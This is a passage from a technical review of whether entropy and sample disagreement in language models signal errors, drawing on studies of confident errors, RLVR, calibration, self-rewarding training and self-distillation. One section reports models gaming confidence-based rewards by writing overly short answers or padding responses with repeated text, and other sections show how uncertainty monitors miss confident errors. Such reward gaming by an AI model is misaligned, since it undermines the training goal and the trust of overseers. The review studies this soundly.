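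A more direct test shows that splitting explains few errors in large Instruct models. Yeom and colleagues combined the probabilities of variant forms among the 50 most likely tokens before choosing one. This corrected 5.7% of the first-token failures in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B but only 2.4% in the Instruct version, or about 4 of its 1,659 errors. In the largest Instruct models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was already on one spelling, but a wrong token had more. The wrong token's probability averaged 0.49 in the largest Llama and 0.57 in the largest Qwen.

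Dispersion tends to rise at the word that gives the answer, even when the answer is correct. In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, average entropy peaked at that word for both right and wrong answers. Entropy there was higher for wrong answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned a falsehood. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tried to rule out that explanation by studying only questions the model could answer. The researchers gave each question to a model six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six responses matched the correct answer exactly.

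They then put the same questions in different settings. In one, a child politely asked for help with a school project. In another, a story with deliberate spelling mistakes described Bob, a weak student who only needed to pass a test. Some answers that had been right six times out of six were now wrong.

The study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the top-two margin and semantic entropy. For each measure, it chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the "certain" side of the threshold. About 20% of one Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

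The 10% to 40% range needs careful interpretation because any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of its threshold, and a first-token probability just above 0.5 is compatible with a lot of dispersion. Comparing the two settings provides evidence that confident errors are more than leftover noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting did so in both, compared with an overlap of under 4% for randomly chosen errors.

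The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used the same knowledge test with more ordinary prompts. When the prompt included the instruction "Offer information that is fully correct and factual", Gemma-2-9B changed its answer for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". With realistic prompts, the three base models gave wrong answers to 3.7% to 10.6% of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. Across base and instruction-tuned models, 9% to 43% of such errors came with high certainty. Together, these ranges suggest that models make confident errors on 0.3% to 5% of the questions they can reliably answer.

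*HACK* sorts errors by knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer the question | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model cannot answer it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Dispersion can warn only of the errors in the "low certainty" column, although errors in the other column may be just as serious.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the rows reflect a real difference by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model could answer, but only 5% to 7% of errors on the rest. The gap supports the division, although most errors in both groups remained. The models in both studies are now old, and none had more than 27 billion parameters.

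### Errors that remain when models admit ignorance

Training a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain removes many of the errors that dispersion could have caught. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 with high dispersion and 40 with low dispersion, and training replaces 50 of the first group and 5 of the second with "I don't know." The model now makes 45 errors, 10 with high dispersion and 35 with low dispersion. A monitor that flags high dispersion would catch 22% of these errors, down from 60% before training.

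In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) similarly expect that as models express uncertainty more often, the remaining errors will be "predominantly confident ones". They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, using many paraphrases, instructions and decoding settings. They called an error a confabulation if the model neither gave the right answer nor expressed uncertainty under any of these conditions.

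Confabulations made up 36% of wrongly answered questions when every instruction asked only for an answer. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut the share to 4%. A question no longer counted as a confabulation if the model expressed uncertainty in any test condition, even if its answer to the original prompt was still wrong and unhedged, so the drop does not mean that the errors disappeared. It shows that the models would admit ignorance on most of these questions when invited to.

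Seven uncertainty-based detectors did worse on the confabulations that remained after the instructions changed, missing 50.4% of them on average, compared with 34.2% under the original instructions. The detectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points for the 50.4% figure.

Kim and colleagues call an answer "confident" if the model did not express uncertainty in words. A bare answer counts as confident even if its first token had a probability of 0.3. The study therefore supports the view that the remaining errors are harder to detect, but it does not show that most of them have low token entropy.

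### Mistakes that every sample shares

Repeated sampling measures how often a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.98, fifteen independent samples will all contain it 74% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Taking a thousand samples would give a more precise estimate of the 0.98 but would still not show whether the answer is right.

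The same problem affects numerical answers. If a model's estimates have an average error of b and a variance of σ², the average of n independent samples has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Averaging more samples reduces variance but not bias. If a model's estimates centre on 12 grams of protein and the true figure is 20, the average moves closer to 12 as samples are added. Averaging people's guesses works well when their errors are independent and tend to cancel out, but samples from one model share its parameters and training data, so a systematic mistake appears in all of them.

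Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found that errors that varied between samples fell sharply with model size, while errors that all the samples repeated stayed at about the same level or rose slightly.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones. The second result follows largely from the study's design, because it selected errors on which every sample agreed, and right answers can't be much more consistent than that. The AUROC for token probability also fell, from a range of 0.65 to 0.86 to a range of 0.46 to 0.63, and this drop is more informative because the selection did not fix it in advance.

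### Combining dispersion with other checks

A detector can be useful without catching every error. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.746, a monitor caught 108 of 200 errors while flagging 20% of the correct outputs. A second check that caught half of the other 92 errors would leave 46. If it also flagged 20% of correct outputs, independently of the first, the two together would flag 36% of them. The benefit depends on whether the checks miss different errors, and another measure of the same model's dispersion would probably miss many of the same 92.

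A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. They trained one classifier on the first model's activations and another on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer, then combined the two scores. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.01 to 0.08. The method requires labelled examples and access to both models' activations.

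The original model's activations can help too. In *HACK*, classifiers trained on activations caught more of the confident errors than methods based on sampling or entropy. Medina and colleagues combined token uncertainty with a measure of how widely the model's activations spread over the course of an answer. Across 18 model-dataset combinations, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.655 for average token log-probability.

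The gain may be modest partly because the score multiplies token uncertainty by 1 + S, where S is the activation measure and lies between 0 and 1. The activation measure can therefore at most double the token uncertainty. An error with a token uncertainty of 0.01 could score no higher than 0.02, so the most confident errors would still look safe.

Checks against outside facts can catch errors that a model repeats consistently. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) describes a system that builds a food database by asking a model for each value repeatedly. If the answers disagree too much, the system looks for the value on the web. It then checks each complete record for contradictions, such as component nutrients that do not add up to their stated total, and uses web evidence to repair serious ones.

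On 30 test ingredients, the median error in nutrient ratios fell from 31.9% with repeated sampling alone to 10.1% with the full system, which cost about $1 per ingredient. The sample is small, and the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from measuring disagreement. But the system did not treat agreement as proof, since values on which all the samples agreed still had to pass the later checks.

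## How training can raise certainty without reducing errors

Training can make a model more certain just by raising the probability of the answers it already favoured. This effect, called sharpening, lowers dispersion whether those answers are right or wrong, but it reduces errors only on questions where the model already favoured the right answer.

### The arithmetic of sharpening

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions and gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Squaring both probabilities for each question and dividing by the sum of the squares sharpens the distribution. A temperature of 0.5 does the same to a next-token distribution. The right answer then has a probability of 0.692 on the first question and 0.308 on the second. Mean accuracy stays at 0.5, but the entropy over the two answers falls from 0.673 to 0.617 nats on each question.

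If we add a third question that starts with a 0.4 probability of a correct answer, mean accuracy over the three falls from 0.467 to 0.436. If the third question starts at 0.6, mean accuracy rises from 0.533 to 0.564. Entropy falls by the same amount in every case, because the entropy of a yes-or-no question doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

If q is the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question, squaring changes it by

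q(1 − q)(2q − 1) / (q² + (1 − q)²)

The change is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Repeated squaring pushes q towards 1 or 0, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer was more likely at the start. That share is one half for the original two questions, one third if the extra question has q = 0.4, and two thirds if it has q = 0.6.

With more than two possible answers, squaring raises the right answer's probability only if that probability is greater than Σp², the chance that two samples agree. The gain can be temporary. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.45 and another has 0.15. The first squaring raises the right answer to 0.416 because the least likely answer loses probability. Three more squarings lower it to 0.381, 0.280 and 0.132. Entropy falls at every step, including the three that reduce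 accuracy.

Squaring is an idealisation, but some training methods have almost the same effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed methods that reward a model for its own confidence. In one of them, the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, and a penalty of strength β discourages drift from the starting model. If the reward stays fixed at its starting values, the best solution gives a response of L tokens a probability proportional to

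p^(1 + 1/(βL))

where p is its original probability. When βL equals 1, this is squaring, and a weaker penalty sharpens more.

### Why RLVR tends to lower entropy

RLVR contains no reward for confidence, yet it usually lowers token entropy. To study this, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm. The model wrote a group of 16 responses to each problem, and a checker graded each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

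Apart from some limits on its size, the update then changes the sampled token's logit at each step in proportion to (1 − p)A, where p is that token's probability and A is the advantage. It changes the logit of every other token v in proportion to −p(v)A. A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

Jin and colleagues argue that positive advantages lower entropy because the model samples likely tokens most often, so those tokens get most of the increases. This can't be the whole explanation. If every token led to right answers equally often, the increases and decreases would cancel out on average, because a likely token gains little each time the model samples it and loses a lot each time the model samples something else. Averaged over many samples, and before dividing by the standard deviation, the change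 in a token's logit is proportional to

p(v) × (success rate after v − average success rate)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time after the first and 40% after the second, for an average success rate of 64%. Training raises the first token's logit in proportion to 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.64), or 0.048, and lowers the second's by the same amount, so entropy falls. If the success rates were swapped, training would lower the likelier token's logit and raise the other's. Correcting this wrong preference would increase dispersion until the two tokens were equally likely, then reduce it as the better one became more likely.

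Earlier theory uses covariance to predict changes in entropy, which should fall when likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. Jin and colleagues measured covariance and entropy during training and found only a weak correlation between the predicted and actual changes. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes plain gradient descent, while most language-model training uses AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

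Their experiments support a large role for positive advantages. The model's entropy was 0.366 before training. It fell to 0.015 after training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and rose to 0.884 after training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. The averaged formula doesn't explain a gap this large, since rewarding a token's successes and penalising its failures both favour the tokens that succeed more often. Random variation in the samples and the details of the optimiser probably matter too.

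In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that, without a term that protects entropy, any optimal solution to the RLVR objective puts all its probability on a single correct response. This overstates the result, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses also earns the full reward. RLVR therefore allows complete certainty but does not require it.

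### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

Jin and colleagues trained 19 versions of the model with different settings. The table shows six of them, with averages over five mathematics tests. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question at a temperature of 1, with no truncation.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
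| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, higher limit on increases | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, advantages of zero or more only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Four updates, advantages of zero or less only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Across all 19 versions, final entropy varied by a factor of 60, while accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Every version made far fewer errors than the original model, including several that ended with higher entropy, so the improvement did not require lower entropy.

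The most direct test of this is the version trained to keep entropy near its starting level. Its training added an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below 0.366. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising. The model's final accuracy on those problems was 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the same training without the bonus.

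GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion since the responses were generated, and this limit affects entropy. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 0.50 can reach 0.60 in one round, but a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Raising the limit to 28% gives unlikely tokens in correct answers more room to grow. This change made the final entropy 30 times as high, with accuracy only one point lower.

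With one update per batch, training on 616 similar problems instead of the full set reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.024. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.1% versus 44.1%, but pass@64 was almost five points lower.

Jin and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between entropy and performance on each test. A positive value means models with higher entropy tended to do better.

| Test | Accuracy | pass@64 |
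|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics and science) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

LiveCodeBench provides the strongest evidence linking lower entropy with fewer errors. The original model got 3.6% of its programs right. Standard GRPO with four updates raised this to 12.4%, but the version with the higher limit on probability increases reached only 5.9%. Part of the difference may come from sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, which harms a more dispersed model more. A lower temperature might have narrowed the gap.

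On IF-Eval, the correlation between entropy and accuracy has the opposite sign, but this result did not carry over to another model. When Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation changed from 0.63 to −0.83. The Llama coefficients appear to come from only six models, so they are imprecise. Even so, the change of sign makes it unsafe to infer accuracy from entropy alone.

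Some individual results look like sharpening, which can make a single attempt more likely to succeed but a large set of attempts less likely to include a correct answer. On MATH500, standard GRPO with four updates raised accuracy from 43.8% to 72.1%, but pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 95.6% to 90.8%.

### More confidence in the answers that remain wrong

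In 2023, OpenAI reported that the pre-trained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training made it considerably less so. That post-training relied on human feedback, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses usually had higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both groups and narrowed the gap between them. The gap narrowed more with an entropy penalty and less with an entropy bonus. They saw the same narrowing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They describe this as poorer calibration, but a gap between averages is closer to what AUROC measures. It can't fully replace AUROC, though, because two groups can move closer together and remain just as easy to separate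 if each becomes less spread out.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, and measured calibration and AUROC separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences over all answers. Positive calibration error counts only the groups where average confidence is higher than accuracy.

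| Average of five benchmarks | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.776 | 0.749 |

(These are averages of the paper's figures for each benchmark. Its own summary gives 0.248 for the second ECE value and 0.796 for the first AUROC, which do not match.)

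Expected calibration error (ECE) fell because accuracy rose, even though overconfidence got worse. The paper's formula for positive calibration error uses only some of the terms in ECE, so it can never exceed ECE. The reported values make sense if they are averages over the overconfident groups alone. If so, confidence in those groups exceeded accuracy by 31 points before training and 36 points afterwards.

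With the lower AUROC, a monitor would miss a larger share of wrong answers. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a monitor with a threshold that flags 20% of right answers would miss 21 of the 51 wrong answers per 100 before training, and 18 of the 40 after. Training cuts total errors by 22% but undetected errors by only 13%. This comparison assumes that someone resets the threshold after training. Average confidence on the 2024 AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, so the old threshold would flag far fewer answers.

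AUROC can also rise. When Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train a model for programming, accuracy on one version of LiveCodeBench rose from 22.8% to 32.0%, and AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.693. AUROC also improved on the other two programming tests, although overconfidence increased on all three. RLVR can therefore make confidence scores less accurate even as they become better at ranking answers.

Extra training can also reduce overconfidence without lowering accuracy. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer and used a separate reward to train only the tokens that expressed it. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, and ECE was 0.128. This ECE is for confidence stated in words, so it does not show that token probabilities became better calibrated.

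### Answers that become more alike

Post-training can also reduce the variety of complete answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers from a post-trained model fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603.

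Of the first 200 questions, 1.0% had only one group with the base version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 28.5% with the version trained to follow instructions. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama model, where the share was 5.5%, and in a Mistral model, where it was 1.0%.

Liu compared three versions of another Mistral-based model to find which stage of training was responsible. The last stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

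| Stage | Questions with one group of answers | Average token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 1.175 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.055 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 0.776 |

DPO accounted for most of the change in both columns, but even after DPO, the model's answers all fell into a single group for only 4% of the questions. For a Llama-based model trained with both DPO and RLVR, the figure was 0.5%. The loss of variety therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model.

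The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison between base and post-trained models. Liu grouped answers by how many pairs of neighbouring characters they shared, which measures wording more than meaning. Grouping by a measure of meaning raised the 40% figure to 79%. The paper also reports that a stricter similarity threshold increases the share of questions whose answers all fall into one group, although its stated rule should have the opposite effect. In a 50-question test, this share fell from 32% to 8% when the answer limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but a 200-question run found 33.5% at the 200-token limit.

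More uniform answers can be an improvement if the model has settled on the right one. Liu does not report how accuracy changed between the training stages, so the study can't show whether errors fell as variety did. It does show that agreement between samples can become less useful as a check after training.

### Rewarding low entropy directly

In RLVR, a fall in entropy is a side effect. Training that rewards low entropy and uses no answer key is a cleaner test of whether lower dispersion leads to fewer errors. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families this way. The reward for each response was the negative of its mean token entropy.

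The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Most scores improved. The table also includes two controls, one that rewarded only the correct answer format and one that gave rewards at random.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
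| Correct format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Low entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

The format reward and random rewards each gave about a third of the average improvement. The rest came from rewarding low entropy, which produced its largest gain on AIME.

Except on GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured these gains on the same questions they used for training, though the training didn't use the answers. This suits adapting a model to a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show how well the gains carry over to new ones. GSM8K had separate training and test problems, and there the low-entropy reward did worse than the format reward for three of the six models. It did slightly better for two others and much better for the Mistral model, which scored 49.2% with the low-entropy reward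 and 39.3% with the format reward.

Low entropy was already associated with correct answers before training. The association was strongest near the end of a response and weak near the beginning. It was also weak for the final answer tokens alone, so the useful signal seems to have come from the later reasoning. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that the method could fail badly if a model were confidently wrong.

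### How the gains turn into collapse

He et al. ran this kind of training for longer, using five rewards based on the model's own outputs to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One was majority voting, which rewards every response that gives the most common answer in its group. At first, majority voting worked as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the responses increasingly agreed with each other while accuracy fell.

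Changing the settings affected when the model collapsed but rarely prevented the collapse. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 20 steps when each update used a single response group. Collapse took about 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and about 220 with 16. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

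The rewards also failed in different ways:

- *Very short answers.* One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token response scores 0.60 and a 100-token response scores 0.006. The model learned to write answers that were too brief.
- *Repetition.* Two rewards averaged confidence over the tokens, including the low-entropy reward that Prabhudesai and colleagues used. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. Adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to 0.059, although the reasoning is no better. The model learned to pad its responses with repeated text.

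Majority voting and a reward for distance from a uniform distribution degraded more slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data. Majority voting compares final answers, so shorter or more repetitive text does not directly raise the reward.

Training can make a model's responses agree almost completely while nearly all of them are wrong. Collapse, as He and colleagues define it, occurs when the majority-vote reward matches the true reward for fewer than 1% of a model's responses. If the majority answer to a problem is right, the two rewards match for every response to it, so a model can fall below 1% only if its majority answer is wrong on nearly every problem. In a test with settings that sped up the process, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. In a separate run, the responses of a base Qwen model agreed completely by about step 180, and almost none of its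 rewards matched by step 200. A monitor would then have had almost no disagreement to detect, even though nearly every answer was wrong.

In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer.

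Training with majority voting remained stable for 600 steps on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. This may help explain the good results of Prabhudesai et al., who trained on only 30 problems for AIME and 83 for AMC. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without greatly changing it elsewhere.

They also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and the responses agreed more often, so the model had become more certain of its errors. Its scores on other problems, from AIME and AMC, still rose.

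### When certainty and accuracy rise together

A model that learns the right answers should usually become more certain of them, so a fall in entropy is not necessarily a bad sign. The following invented outcomes for the two yes-or-no questions all have the same final entropy.

| | Right answer to question 1 | Right answer to question 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
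| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.673 |
| The model learns both answers | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.423 |
| The model sharpens both preferences | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.423 |
| The model learns two wrong answers | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.423 |

RLVR often produces the first of these outcomes, at least on average. Jin and colleagues found that standard GRPO more than doubled the mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Ma and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 11 points. In both cases the reward came from checking the answers, so it could favour a right answer to which the model had given a low probability.

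Some of the gains also seem too broad for sharpening alone to explain. On the 2025 AIME problems, GRPO with four updates per batch raised pass@64 from 33.3% to 56.7%, or from 10 to 17 problems out of 30. Sharpening usually makes rare answers rarer, so it would seldom help a model solve a problem it had failed in all 64 attempts. The 56.7% is probably somewhat too high, because Jin and colleagues used this test to choose which saved version of the model to evaluate.

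Training a model on its own majority answers can also change those answers, as well as make them more frequent. He et al. report that the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% when it took a majority vote over 1,024 samples. After majority-vote training on the test problems, without their correct answers, a single sample was right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the original majority answer to each problem more frequent, single-sample accuracy could have risen only to about 50.8%. The model must therefore have changed some of its majority answers, perhaps because what it learned on one problem helped with another.

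The paper reports these results as AIME 2024 scores, but they look more like AMC scores. In experiments by Jin and colleagues with an answer key, the same model scored at most 34.4% on AIME 2024 and between 62% and 75% on AMC 2023. A labelling mistake would not affect the comparison between the majority vote and the trained model, as long as both figures come from the same test.

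## A case where accuracy rose and dispersion changed unevenly

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple described simple self-distillation (SSD), which trains a model on its own unchecked programs. The models became considerably better at programming, although the training used no answer key or reward. Sharpening alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that SSD reduces dispersion at some steps and preserves or increases it at others.

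### The method and its results

In SSD, a model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems and is then trained on those solutions with supervised fine-tuning. Nobody runs the programs before training, and the only filter removes empty responses and single-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote its solutions at temperature 1.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.8, then trained on them for about eight passes.

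The main benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. The model wrote ten programs for each problem, and automatic tests checked whether each program worked.

| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Before SSD | After SSD |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, all problems | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| pass@5, all problems | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| pass@1, hard problems | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| pass@5, hard problems | 31.1% | 54.1% |

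Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points in pass@1. The smallest gain is fewer than three problems out of 131, so it could be chance. The gain for Qwen3-30B-Instruct is much less likely to be chance, and its pass@1 also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on the 374 problems of LiveCodeBench v5. Its pass@5 rose more than its pass@1 on both problem sets, whereas sharpening tends to help single attempts but hurt repeated ones.

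Changing the temperature of the original model did not produce the same gain. Its pass@1 ranged only from 41.3% to 43.5%, so its best result was still 11.8 points below SSD. This comparison slightly favors SSD, because the sweep varied the temperature but kept the recommended truncation, and because Zhang and colleagues explored SSD's settings on LiveCodeBench v6, the benchmark used for the comparison. SSD's gain on v5 suggests that tuning to the benchmark explains only part of the difference.

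### Why a model can learn from its own samples

If a model trained on its own samples, drawn at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the average update would be zero at the start because each token would appear, on average, as often as the model's probabilities already imply. SSD avoids this by using temperature and truncation to change those frequencies.

The effect differs from step to step. Zhang and colleagues call a step a lock if only one or very few tokens are acceptable, such as the value after "if n ==" in a program. The rest of the probability at a lock lies in the distractor tail. They call a step a fork if several plausible tokens lead to different solutions, such as a loop or a recursive call. They do not test whether these are forking tokens, which would require resampling to confirm that the answer changes.

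The table applies the settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to two invented steps.

| | Original probabilities | At T = 1.6 | After top-p at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.97, and three tokens at 0.01 | 0.85, and three at 0.049 | 1.00 |
| Fork | 0.57, 0.38, and five tokens at 0.01 | 0.46, 0.36, and five at 0.037 | 0.56, 0.44 |

Training moves the model towards the last column. At the lock only the leading token survives, while at the fork both main options survive and become slightly more even. The training loss at a step splits into two parts:

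loss = −ln K + (mismatch among the kept tokens)

K is the total probability that the model being trained gives to the tokens kept after truncation. The first part lowers the probability of every discarded token. The second part is smallest when the model divides its probability among the kept tokens in the target proportions. Nearly all of the effect comes from the first part at a lock, but both parts matter at a fork.

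The same settings can also weaken a lock. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.90 and ten distractors have 0.01 each. At a temperature of 1.6, the right token falls to 0.62, so top-p at 0.8 keeps five distractors as well. The training target for the right token is then 0.77, below the original 0.90. Whether SSD makes a lock safer therefore depends on the shape of its tail.

### One fork and three locks

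Zhang and colleagues use a toy task to show why one temperature cannot suit every step. A run succeeds only if the model picks the right token at one fork and then at each of three locks. A low temperature helps the model avoid distractors at the locks but makes it repeat its most likely choice at the fork. With a high temperature, the model tries other choices at the fork more often but also picks more distractors at the locks. Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off the precision-exploration conflict.

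A simplified version can use the two steps above. Let the right token at the fork be the second likeliest, with a probability of 0.38. The chance of success is then

P(success) = P(right at fork) × P(right at lock)³

Suppose also that training leaves each discarded token with a probability of 0.0001, and that the decoder applies no truncation.

| Temperature | Fork, before | Three locks, before | Success, before | Fork, after | Three locks, after | Success, after |
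|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Before training, success peaks at about 0.36 at a temperature just below 1. After training, the locks can withstand more randomness, and success peaks at about 0.45 near a temperature of 1.4.

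The original toy has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and an extra choice at the start. Its best success rate rose from 8.3% at a temperature of 0.64 to 13.8% at 2.09. That gap of 5.4 points was the largest across six top-p settings, and the smallest was 1.4 points.

In both versions, the model's most likely token at the fork is wrong. If the token with probability 0.57 were right, greedy decoding would succeed every time without any training. If both main tokens led to working programs, choosing between them would not affect whether a single attempt succeeded. More exploration at a fork therefore raises pass@1 only where the most likely token is worse than the alternatives. It can raise pass@5 in more cases, because five attempts are less likely to share the same mistake. The toy example shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how often real programs contain such forks.

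### How entropy can fall and rise at once

At the invented fork, total entropy falls from 0.92 nats to 0.69 if the model fits its target perfectly. Over the same change, the entropy among the two surviving tokens rises from 0.673 to 0.685 nats. The two figures are compatible because total entropy splits into three parts, just as it did for connectives and content:

H = H(kept or discarded) + K × H(among kept) + (1 − K) × H(among discarded)

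Before training, the three parts are 0.20, 0.64 and 0.08 nats. Training reduces the first and third to zero and raises the second to 0.69. Total entropy at each lock falls from 0.17 nats to zero. Over the four-step path, it falls from 1.42 to 0.69 nats, although the model is now more evenly divided between the two options that matter.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-Instruct before and after SSD. With tokens ranked from most to least likely, cumulative probability rose faster after SSD, which suggests a thinner tail. They then raised the temperature and applied the same truncation to both models. In the original model, usually little more than one token survived, so the temperature had almost no effect. After SSD, more tokens survived, and the entropy among them rose much more as the temperature increased. The difference remained when the top 20 tokens held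 a similar share of the probability in both models.

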